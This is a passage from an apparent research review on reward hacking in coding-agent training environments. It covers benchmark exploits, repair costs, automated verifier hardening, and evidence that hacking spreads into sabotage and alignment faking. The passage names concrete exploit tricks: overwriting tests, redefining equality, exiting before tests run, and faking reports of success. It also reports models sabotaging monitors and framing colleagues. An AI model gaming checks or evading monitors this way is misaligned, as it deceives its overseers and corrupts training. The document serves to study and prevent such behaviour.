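Engineers usually close an exploit like these by adding a test that the reference solution must pass and the exploit must fail. Rajan had a language model write such tests for tasks that looked worth repairing. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. The causes were ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place. One test was written as if a function that encodes text should decode it.

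A bad repair of this kind can be worse for training than the original flaw. Every correct patch now scores 0, so training can reinforce only attempts that satisfy the faulty test by some trick.

Asking another model whether the new tests work is not a reliable check. In Rajan's experiments, a model acting as judge approved 92 tests as blocking a particular exploit. Running the code could settle 61 of these cases, and the judge was right in 31. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the reference solution and 16 let the exploit through. In one run, with a small sample of eight exploitable tasks, the judge reported that seven were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In other runs, Rajan's own software aimed most of the repairs at the wrong versions of the exploits and raised no error, so repairs could look finished when they weren't.

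Results were much better when Rajan kept only the tests that, when run on real code, accepted the reference solution and rejected the wrong patch. A model wrote such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. So a model can write the tests, provided that a correct solution exists to run them against.

Exploits that depend on what the model can access need a different check. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task in which a model had read the official fix in the project's history. They removed the history and replayed the model's recorded commands, which now failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and a model opened it in one of seven fresh attempts. After the team deleted the copy, no further attempt reached the protected material, and one solved the task honestly. Because the replay had tested only the old route, Luo and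 colleagues recommend fresh attempts after every repair, although they followed only three tasks from start to finish.

A single round of new attempts may not show whether a repair worked, either. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that many exploitable tasks have several distinct exploits, some of which appear only once the first is blocked. Robotics engineers face the same problem, but for a walking robot a new check can take only minutes on one GPU.

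### What 404 hours of work bought

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a rare case in which the people doing the repairs recorded their time. In the last of three rounds of repair, audits by language models flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a person reviewed one of those audits. Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, then spent 404 hours judging whether the flags were correct. They rejected flags on 45 tasks. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the task tried to solve it from the new text alone. The correction was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

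Counting all three rounds and a final review, these were the main defects in the 480 tasks that the team repaired or discarded:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or container decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
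| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 surviving tasks and confirmed exploits in 23. In one, a program meant to rewrite search queries was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. On a further 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests, but Rajan could not tell whether it was correct.

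This is largely because most of the work went into tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions, as the table shows. Only the fourth and fifth rows, 56 tasks in all, cover tasks that were too easy to pass. The engineers did not write new tests, so they nearly always threw out a task when they found its tests too weak. Weak tests that nobody flagged stayed in. The 404 hours therefore made the benchmark fairer, but searching for every exploitable test would have been a different and probably longer job.

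Scaling the figure up gives a rough idea of the labour for a training set:

404 hours ÷ 731 tasks × 10,000 tasks ≈ 5,500 hours

That is about three people working full time for a year. The estimate assumes that the larger set has the same share of flawed tasks, that its tasks are equally hard to understand, that engineers find no repairs they can reuse, and that one pass of repairs is enough. Mass-produced tasks may well have more flaws than a published benchmark, which would raise the total, while reusable repairs would lower it. The 404 hours may also leave out work from the second round, in which engineers revised 387 tasks. Rajan's sample suggests that the repaired set would still contain exploitable tasks.

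Software can do some of the auditing and repair, but people still have to check its suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, the maintainers eventually repaired only 57% of the tasks that the audit software flagged. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs fixed the cause of a defect, while others just loosened a check until the symptom went away. They let the software propose changes but not make them.

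### What a task costs

At an assumed $100 an hour, 5,500 hours of repair would cost $550,000, or $55 for each of 10,000 tasks. That is modest next to the $2 million to $20 million that the tasks themselves would cost, based on the range of $200 to $2,000 a task that covers most of the estimates Barber and Denain collected. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. These prices already include some hardening. One founder told them that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for reward hacking, but nobody gave a separate price for that checking.

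Simulated websites and office programs have a different cost structure. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share such a copy, so one correction to it reaches them all, as with a robot simulator.

The computing time can cost more than the task. Erdil and colleagues estimate it like this:

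500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 for one training run

Erdil and colleagues assume that a lab uses each task in five runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They work at Mechanize, which builds and sells training environments, and they use the figure to argue that labs should buy more expensive tasks. The figure was also a forecast, since the rollouts they were seeing in August 2025 averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives $96 a run. The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, so it measures what the lab could have earned by selling the computing time, and the lab's own costs may be lower. Using groups of 8 rollouts, as Together AI did, would cut the total to an eighth.

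Even so, by this estimate, it is expensive to discover an exploit after a run has finished. Repeating the run with 10,000 repaired tasks would cost $4.8 million, at $480 a task. A lab avoids that cost if it repairs the environment before training, and on these figures it would be worth spending far more than $55 a task to do so.

### Cheap audits and graders that held

Finding flaws, however, was cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on the model calls for the attacks and comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the 873 SWE-smith patches with their reference solutions cost $45.88, or about five cents each, and the whole audit of NVIDIA's data cost $2.51. These figures exclude Rajan's own time and a few hours of computing to run the containers, and they cover only the flaws that one attacker happened to find. But at five cents a patch, a lab could check one passing patch for each of 10,000 tasks for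 about $500.

Some verifiers also resist attack well. Rajan ran the same model on four benchmarks from 2026, making one attempt without access to the tests and at least one with it. DeepSWE 1.1 is a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's model.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
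| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

In all four, the model can type any command, so the action spaces are about equally large. Yet the share of exploitable tasks ranges from 1.5% to 23%, which suggests that the difficulty of preventing reward hacking depends much more on the quality of the verifiers than on the size of the action space.

Models also don't always exploit a task that can be exploited. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches that five leading models submitted to DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed only 12 as wrong.

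Terminal-Bench-Science tasks require scientific results such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 up to an hour on each task, with instructions to study how the grading might work and try at least three kinds of attack, but not to read the tests or tamper with the grader. The model scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. Because tampering was off limits, this result is evidence about the strength of the checks, but not about whether the model could have reached the grader.

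Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Thirty-five graders rejected every clearly wrong version. One of the other five accepted a table with all its locations missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. Rajan wrote working fixes for four of the five. The last grader accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility with every value 34% too high. Before anyone could fix it, a specialist would have to decide how much error to allow the method.

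## Repairing environments while training runs

All the audits and repairs described so far took place outside training. When an exploit appears during a run, engineers can change the reward, the data or the environment. Lu, Mao and colleagues compared all three approaches at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026).

The model that "fixed" a date function by pasting in a table of expected answers would have earned a reward of 1, and an intervention on the reward gives that attempt 0 instead. The tests remain just as weak, so the intervention depends on a detector to catch such attempts. If the detector misses a disguised table, the model earns full reward, and if it flags an honest solution, training pushes the model away from good work. The approach can still succeed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties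 and other methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best of them matched the performance of training without the flaw and produced no significant increase in hacking, although results varied between runs and imperfect detectors caused problems. When the detector reads the model's written reasoning, the model can escape the penalty by continuing to take shortcuts but no longer mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in one small training run.

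Developers can also intervene on the data, either by removing the date task from training or by keeping the task and leaving the flagged attempt out of the update. Honest solutions then lose no reward, but the model gets less practice. If a single flag removes a whole task, even a low false alarm rate can remove many tasks. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, and all 16 attempts at a task are honest and pass. The task then has a 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, chance of being removed each time it comes up.

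Engineers can repair the environment by adding more dates to the tests, so that the table of answers no longer passes. For the rest of the run, an honest repair then scores higher than the same exploit, even if no detector notices the next attempt. Engineers can change the environment before training, during it or both.

### Weaker models prepare verifiers for stronger ones

A difficulty with hardening an environment before training is that the model in training may become better at finding exploits than whoever searched for them beforehand. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model can make up for this disadvantage with extra computing time and access to the verifier's code.

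To measure how common exploits were, researchers first had three leading models try to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without seeing the verifiers. The models found exploits in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models faked it in three unrelated ways: with empty software packages, a dummy process, and a program that just prints the three resolutions. A repair aimed at one of these exploits would leave the others open.

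The hardening system first moves the verifier into its own container. After each attempt, it copies only listed output files there for scoring, so the model cannot touch the tests or the programs that run them. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, then acts as both attacker and fixer. The attacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer proposes a change to the verifier, the model's container or the list of files.

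The change takes effect only if it passes three checks. A review must find that it doesn't weaken the existing tests, earlier honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh model that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution must still be able to solve the task. The attacker then starts on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that took no part in the hardening, attacked the tasks before and after. KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, and GPT-5.6-Terra, another of OpenAI's weaker models, hardened them. SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

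| Benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without seeing the verifier | Attacks with the verifier in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

Before the hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of these tasks without seeing the verifier. Afterwards, 201 of those 295 withstood three more attempts. But an attacker that can read the verifier still succeeds most of the time. A model in training normally cannot read a verifier in a separate container, so the attacks in the middle column are closer to its situation. However, it makes thousands of attempts and gets a score after each, so it may find some of the remaining flaws by chance.

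The repeated rounds mattered because each repair gave the attacker a new target. One task involved a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. At first, the system copied the whole project folder to the verifier, so the attacker could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer restricted the copy to one source file and added fresh tests. The attacker then disabled the function that those tests used to compare numbers. When the fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. In later attacks, the attacker invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or quit early, and the fixer made another repair each time. Opus 5, which could see the verifier, failed in all three attempts against the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once,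 after seeing a whole batch of attacks.

Across the Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5 could see the verifier and succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after a single repair of that kind, compared with 63.1% after the full series. Letting the weaker attacker see the code was also important, as Opus 5's final success rate was 91.2% without it.

The three checks protected honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the success rate of honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. In one task, a proposed repair let all 11 earlier solutions pass, but its list omitted a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. After the fresh model's attempt failed, the fixer put the file back.

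### A flaw that nobody exploits until step 72

Zeng and colleagues left using their loop during training to later work. Lu and colleagues did repair tasks during training, on 256 coding tasks they built for the purpose. The tasks come in eight families of 32, and each family has its own planted flaw. In one family the model can edit the tests, in another it can read a file of expected results, and in a third it can redefine what "equal" means so that any answer matches the right one.

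They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 11,000 sample solutions. Although 3,000 of these were exploits, the model did not cheat on a separate set of test tasks before GRPO began. They then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step.

Without intervention, exploits were rare for the first 50 steps. They then spread quickly, passed the team's outbreak threshold at step 72, and made up 66% of attempts in the last ten steps. Early hacking grew 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, as expected from the GRPO table of advantages.

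Hardening each task before this run barely helped. Over the whole run, the model being trained hacked in 37.2% of attempts, about the same as with no hardening. The repair model could fix only exploits that were already findable at the start, and it fixed 9 of the 256 tasks. Two of the families received no repairs because no attempt had yet produced the exploits they allowed. A task can therefore look safe because the current policy is too weak to exploit it. This result doesn't rule out early hardening with a more thorough search, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues, whose attacker reads the verifier and attacks again after every repair.

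### Repair in five steps

Repairing an environment during training begins with leaving the reward unchanged for the attempt that revealed the flaw, so the model gains nothing at that step by disguising what it did.

Next, software inspects what the code does in every attempt that passed, ignoring the model's explanation of it. It flags changes to the tests, reads of data files that a solution should not need, custom definitions of equality, and programs that quit before any test has run. It also reruns the solution in a clean container without the stray files, so any exploit that depends on those files fails.

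A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then receives the project, the exploit and the evidence, and proposes a patch. It chooses from seven kinds of change, such as locking the test files, moving expected answers out of reach or adding new tests. It is not allowed to change the written task description, which prevents it from repairing a task by making it easier.

The patch must now pass three checks, and the repair model has up to three tries:

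1. The description, the function names and the existing tests are intact.
2. The exploit fails.
3. The reference solution still passes, and so do earlier attempts that passed without raising a flag.

These checks also filter out false alarms. Suppose the software flags an honest date function because it runs slowly. An acceptable patch would have to reject that function and accept the reference solution, although both convert every date correctly. Lu and colleagues prove that no such patch exists if every patch that follows the description treats all correct solutions alike. Real tests often violate that condition by requiring things the instructions don't mention, as many did in SWE-Bench Pro. In this experiment, however, the checks rejected every patch that resulted from a false alarm. The software raised 448 false alarms across two runs with 29,709 honest passing solutions.

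Finally, the system tries an accepted patch on similar tasks and keeps it wherever the reference solution still passes. Eleven patches, copied 341 times, covered all 256 tasks. The repairs took 0.49 GPU-hours, while a training run took 108 to 196. The system also worked when Lu and colleagues hid the family labels and had it find similar tasks by comparing file permissions and test structure.

Once the environment is repaired, the exploit scores 0 from the next training step. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a task use the exploit and one solves the task as intended. Before the repair, all eight score 1, so every advantage is zero. After the repair, the intended solution has an advantage of +2.47 and each exploit has an advantage of −0.35.

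### Penalties, dropped tasks and repairs compared

Lu and colleagues used the same detector for each intervention. They then tested the trained models on 120 new tasks whose flaws had not been fixed, and used a separate, stricter check to determine which solutions were correct.

| Intervention | Hacking over the whole run | Hacking on new tasks | New tasks solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
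| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Drop flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Penalise flagged attempts | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Leave flagged attempts out of the update | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment and spread repairs | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Over the run's 40,960 attempts, online repair cut the number of hacks from about 15,000 to about 25. Before the run, the model had solved 24.2% of the new tasks within eight tries, so by this measure, training without repairing the flaws taught it nothing useful.

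Dropping tasks failed because the detector raised false alarms. By step 55, it had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and the model kept training on the last five.

Penalties and masking (leaving flagged attempts out) both nearly ended hacking, so most of the improvement came from stopping the exploits, whatever the method. Lu and colleagues offer reasons why repair did even better. The detector mistook slow but valid programs for exploits when they timed out in the clean container, and the penalty gave zero to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. With masking, 18.2% of the groups, mostly on hard tasks, had no score differences left to learn from. For a different penalty, a language model judged the code without seeing the reasoning or comments. The model trained with this penalty solved 39.2% of the new tasks. The judge wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, about 86 for every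 real exploit it caught.

Models trained with repair solved 56 new tasks, compared with 48 for masking. The team calculated a probability of about 4% that so large a difference would arise by chance, but their test covers variation between tasks, not between training runs. Each method had one run, all with the same random seed, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* found that runs can differ a good deal. On another 64 tasks, with kinds of flaw that had not appeared in training, the three methods hardly differed. None led to any hacking, and the models solved between 51% and 54% of the tasks on the first try.

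A further comparison separates the timing of the repairs from their spread.

| | Repairs stay on their own task | Repairs spread to similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% hacking, 20.8% solved | 0.05% hacking, 41.7% solved |
| During training | 0.30% hacking, 44.2% solved | 0.06% hacking, 46.7% solved |

Hardening tasks before training worked almost as well as repairing them during training when each patch was copied to similar tasks. Six patches secured 192 of the 256 tasks this way. The two task families with undiscovered exploits remained vulnerable, but the model hardly ever exploited them in 160 steps. Lu and colleagues think that fixing most of the flaws kept exploits too rare to spread in the remaining tasks. The exploits might have spread in a longer run.

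All of this took place in favourable conditions. The model was small, each attempt was a single reply that edited a Python project, and the flaws came in eight families of equal size. A model that issues dozens of commands in a container can interfere in many more places, and Lu and colleagues leave that case for later work.

### Repairs for weak tests

Those repairs took little work because many tasks shared the same flaws. Weaknesses in tests usually differ from task to task, so Lu and colleagues built 32 more tasks to study them. In these tasks, the verifier was already well protected but checked only two or three examples.

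One of these tasks gives a whole number *a* and asks for the largest possible common divisor of two numbers built from the binary digits of *a* and some smaller number. The task's two examples were 3 and 7, which both have the answer 1. The model learned to return 1 whenever *a* is one less than a power of two, which passes both examples but fails for 15, where the right answer is 5. The program touches no forbidden files and behaves the same in a clean container, so the detectors described above did not flag it. With those detectors alone, the model hacked in 22.2% of attempts, compared with 22.3% when the system made no repairs.

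Lu and colleagues therefore added another detector. It generates five new inputs from the task description and runs all the passing attempts on them. If two attempts give different answers, at least one is wrong. If they all agree, the software still checks whether the shared answer contradicts the description. The repair model then writes new test inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Rajan found that most model-written tests rejected the reference solution, and using that solution to produce the expected outputs avoids much of this problem.

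Hacking fell to 2.1%. On new tasks, the model solved 35.0% within eight tries, up from 31.7% with no repairs, but the run with the blind detectors also reached 35.0%, so this small gain may be unrelated to the reduction in hacking. The 32 tasks received 88 repairs, nearly three per task, while the main experiment needed one new patch for every 23 tasks. A language model can do the extra work, but the work grows with the number of tasks, much as the engineers' hours did on SWE-Bench Pro.

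### When the repair comes too late

Repairs don't have to take effect immediately. When Lu and colleagues delayed every patch by 20 steps, the model still solved 45.0% of the new tasks. With a delay of 50 steps it solved 39.2%, and hacking during training stayed below 0.4%. With both delays, the patches arrived before hacking would have risen sharply, so a lab could prepare patches without pausing the run.

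Repair worked much less well when it began after hacking had become widespread. The team took a model that was already hacking in 88.3% of its training attempts and repaired its environments for 80 steps. Hacking on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps because the patched verifiers no longer accepted the exploits. But the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on new, unpatched tasks, so the repairs had barely reduced its tendency to hack.

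### Rules that nobody can check exactly

Many goals, unlike converting dates, have no correct answer to test a patch against. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies what patching achieves for such goals. Its test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated systems of social rules, 32 of which come from real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes.

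In one environment, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's conditions. The model is not told to look for loopholes, but during reinforcement learning it planned to buy a cheaper ticket to a city further on and get off at the connection. The plan included taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final city, and leaving frequent flyer accounts off the booking. It matched nine of the ten amendments on record for that set of rules.

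The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes several plans. A second language model translates each plan into permitted actions, simulates the outcome and scores it. Each successful loophole becomes a written rule in the next prompt. Training then continues, and any later plan that breaks one of these rules scores zero. Across the 32 historical systems, the model rediscovered 61% of the real amendments. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model found.

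Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many of the patches banned the wording of a strategy but left its mechanism available, so the model moved to the nearest unblocked strategy. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, it kept the same exploit and adapted the plan to the wording of each new rule.

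This outcome is more likely in this set-up because the reward includes a bonus for beating the best score so far, which favours new loopholes over familiar ones, and because nothing tests a patch before it joins the list. The Tencent system, by contrast, replays the exploit and discards any patch that fails to stop it. Language models also do the simulating and the judging, although the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. SocioHack is therefore evidence about untested patches to rules written in ordinary language, and weaker evidence about software, where running the code can show whether a patch works.

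### Why the score alone cannot reveal the flaw

Each successful repair so far used information that the reward does not contain, such as a reference solution or a second run in a clean container. Moya and colleagues prove that some such information is necessary. They assume a verifier that never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one. Let *p* be the share of answers it accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. The share of answers that are really correct is then

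*p* × (1 − *q*)

Training raises *p*, the share of answers that are accepted, but does not control *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *p* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%, the reward improves but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 40% to 36%. Growth in *q* can also lead to further growth. Wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so, other things being equal, training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The sudden outbreak in the Tencent run fits this description, although the theory does not guarantee continued growth.

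The proof of the main result compares a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so the model receives the same updates and writes the same answers, and the complete training record is identical. A monitor that has only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record can be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. These limits apply to the worst case, and a monitor that understands what the task requires can use that knowledge to rule out some of the possible worlds.

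Moya and colleagues then add audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their correction makes the audited errors less likely, using only changes that don't affect the growth of *p*. Since every accepted answer is either right or wrong and their total probability grows as before, the right answers gain whatever probability the wrong ones lose.

They tried this on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

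Checking a quarter of the answers by hand is still a lot of work, and the theory assumes that audits are always correct. Lu and colleagues tested a related method, devised by Li and colleagues, using a perfect checker on about 30% of the attempts. It needed 12,160 checks, and the model solved 40.0% of the new tasks, the same as with masking. An audit corrects the score of only one answer, while a repaired test keeps scoring correctly for the rest of the run, so experts with limited time will often correct more scores by repairing tests than by auditing answers.

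### How much of the repair bill remains

The Tencent experiment is good evidence against Patel and AJ's claim that changes during training are hard to make for language models, at least for flaws that many tasks share. The system found and repaired these flaws and checked the repairs in the background, using less than 0.5% of a run's computing time. How much computing time this approach saves depends on how much the tasks have in common. Real collections of tasks seem to lie between the two experiments, since a shared repair was enough for about a third of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

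There is less evidence from large commercial models. Patel and AJ reported a drop in reward hacking for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which suggests that a leading lab had found repair practical by the time they published their argument. But Anthropic changed more than the environments, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from repairing them, or how much work the repairs took.

Automating the repair of weak tests mainly replaces engineers' hours with computing time. In a separate trial, the repair model strengthened 30 of the 32 weakly tested tasks. It could do this because each task came with a correct solution to run the new tests against and a description of what was wanted. Lu and colleagues expect that people will still have to review incomplete descriptions. Specialists will also still have to set the error margins for scientific graders, such as the one for magnetic maps.

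## What undiscovered flaws teach a model, and when models leave flaws unused

Even the carefully repaired benchmarks described above contained exploitable tasks, so some flaws will survive in any large training set. If a model used each exploit only where it found it, the only harm would be wasted practice and inflated scores. Experiments since late 2025 suggest that learning to exploit flaws can also affect a model's behavior elsewhere, but how much depends heavily on the model and the training setup.

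### From skipped tests to sabotage

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues told a pretrained model about some exploits, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model could end a program before any test ran, create an object that counts as equal to everything, or change the test report to "passed".

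The model learned these exploits and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear well behaved. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the model's misalignment score, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it.

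MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked:

1. They prevented the model from hacking in the first place, which is also what environment repair aims to do.
2. They made the safety training more varied. Safety training on chat-style prompts had improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.
3. They used inoculation prompting, which leaves the flaw in place and tells the model during training that exploiting it is acceptable.

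### Weaker effects in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the experiment exactly, because they had neither the model nor the environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it with public tools at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They put the same three flaws into difficult programming problems and trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They either described the exploits in the prompt and asked the model not to use them, or first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits and left them out of the prompt.

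All four models learned to hack in the first version, but only the two Olmo models did so in the second. The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on documents, with two runs each:

| Training run | Average over six misbehaviour tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
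| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the average in the top row comes from a single test, in which the model can frame a colleague. Olmo 7B also came to misbehave slightly more when the team trained it with the flaws fixed, so the exploits may not explain its whole score. In two of the four models, the documents raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models, or exploits that are harder to memorise, might produce a stronger effect.

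Another experiment found almost no wider misbehaviour. Researchers trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of flawed coding environments without telling them about the exploits. Both learned to hack, and they also hacked more often in some unfamiliar environments. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But the models' scores on tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users stayed close to zero. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition.

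The habit of exploiting flaws seems to spread more easily than outright malice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper by researchers at IBM and the University of Notre Dame, describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, a model answers questions and reports whether each answer is right, but the environment audits only some reports. When audits were rare, models learned to report that every answer was right.

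According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, exploits learned in one game generally carried over to others and helped models discover new exploits sooner. A second model also cheated more after training on a cheating model's outputs. A lab that trains new models on older models' successful attempts could therefore pass on an exploit even if every verifier in the new run is sound.

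### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

The date-conversion task shows why inoculation prompting might work. Suppose the prompt asks for a proper repair, but the model pastes in a table of expected answers and earns the reward. The update makes the model more likely to use such tables, and perhaps to ignore what users ask for. In the text that language models learn from, people who cheat at one thing are often dishonest about others, so the update may also strengthen other kinds of dishonesty.

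Now suppose the training prompt allows any method of passing the tests. Using the table then complies with the instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to make the model disobedient or dishonest in general. In Anthropic's experiments, this kind of prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model kept using the exploits.

That explanation is plausible but not settled. The researchers who trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS also tried the opposite prompt, which called reward hacking unacceptable and told the model never to do it. If the explanation is right, rewarding the model for breaking such a clear rule should have made it misbehave more widely. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but no wider misbehaviour appeared. These models had shown almost no wider misbehaviour before, so the result may not apply to models that are more prone to it.

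Under inoculation prompting, the exploit also still earns the reward, so the model gets little practice at the intended task and developers still have a misleading score. Permission to cheat may even make the exploit spread faster. EleutherAI's models, for example, rarely learned to use planted flaws unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After training, the model still knows the exploits it practised and may use them without permission.

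### Models that pursue the reward itself

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of reward-seeking models, which pursue whatever produces their reward, such as a grader's approval, and do the intended task only when that helps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, summarises the study's main finding as a link between cheating learned in training and more serious misalignment later.

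Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well wherever the grader is accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right, which during training looked just like seeking the coin.

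To distinguish the two motives, the team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, took copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained them on synthetic documents about what the grader and others, such as the user, prefer. Suppose that, according to the documents, the grader prefers short answers and users prefer long ones. A copy that then writes shorter answers is following the grader. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training continues, and that the resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward.

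In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training.

### Paying a model to report the flaw

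One proposal is to let the model report an exploitable task during training instead of exploiting it. An accepted report would earn slightly more than passing the tests, perhaps 1.1 points instead of 1. The report would have to explain the exploit and include two nearly identical submissions that both deserve to fail, only one of which uses the exploit. If that one passes and the other fails, the flaw is real. Several language models would check each report, a human security expert would confirm it, and engineers would then repair the task.

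The GRPO formula shows how much effect the bonus itself could have. Each group below contains eight attempts at one task, with one accepted report.

| The other seven attempts | Advantage of the report | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exploits, 3 honest failures | +0.87 | +0.69 | −1.21 |
| 7 exploits | +2.47 | −0.35 | none |

In the first group, training still reinforces the exploit almost as strongly as it reinforces the report. The bonus discourages the exploit only when nearly every attempt already passes. Until then, most of the benefit would have to come from repairing the task soon after the report.

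A model could also earn the bonus by filing false reports, so the proposal includes some tasks that engineers believe are secure and penalises models that repeatedly report flaws in them. It also includes tasks with known flaws and heavily penalises models that exploit those flaws without reporting them. The scheme is untested, and it could make models better at finding exploits because it rewards them for looking.

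### Why a model might decline the reward

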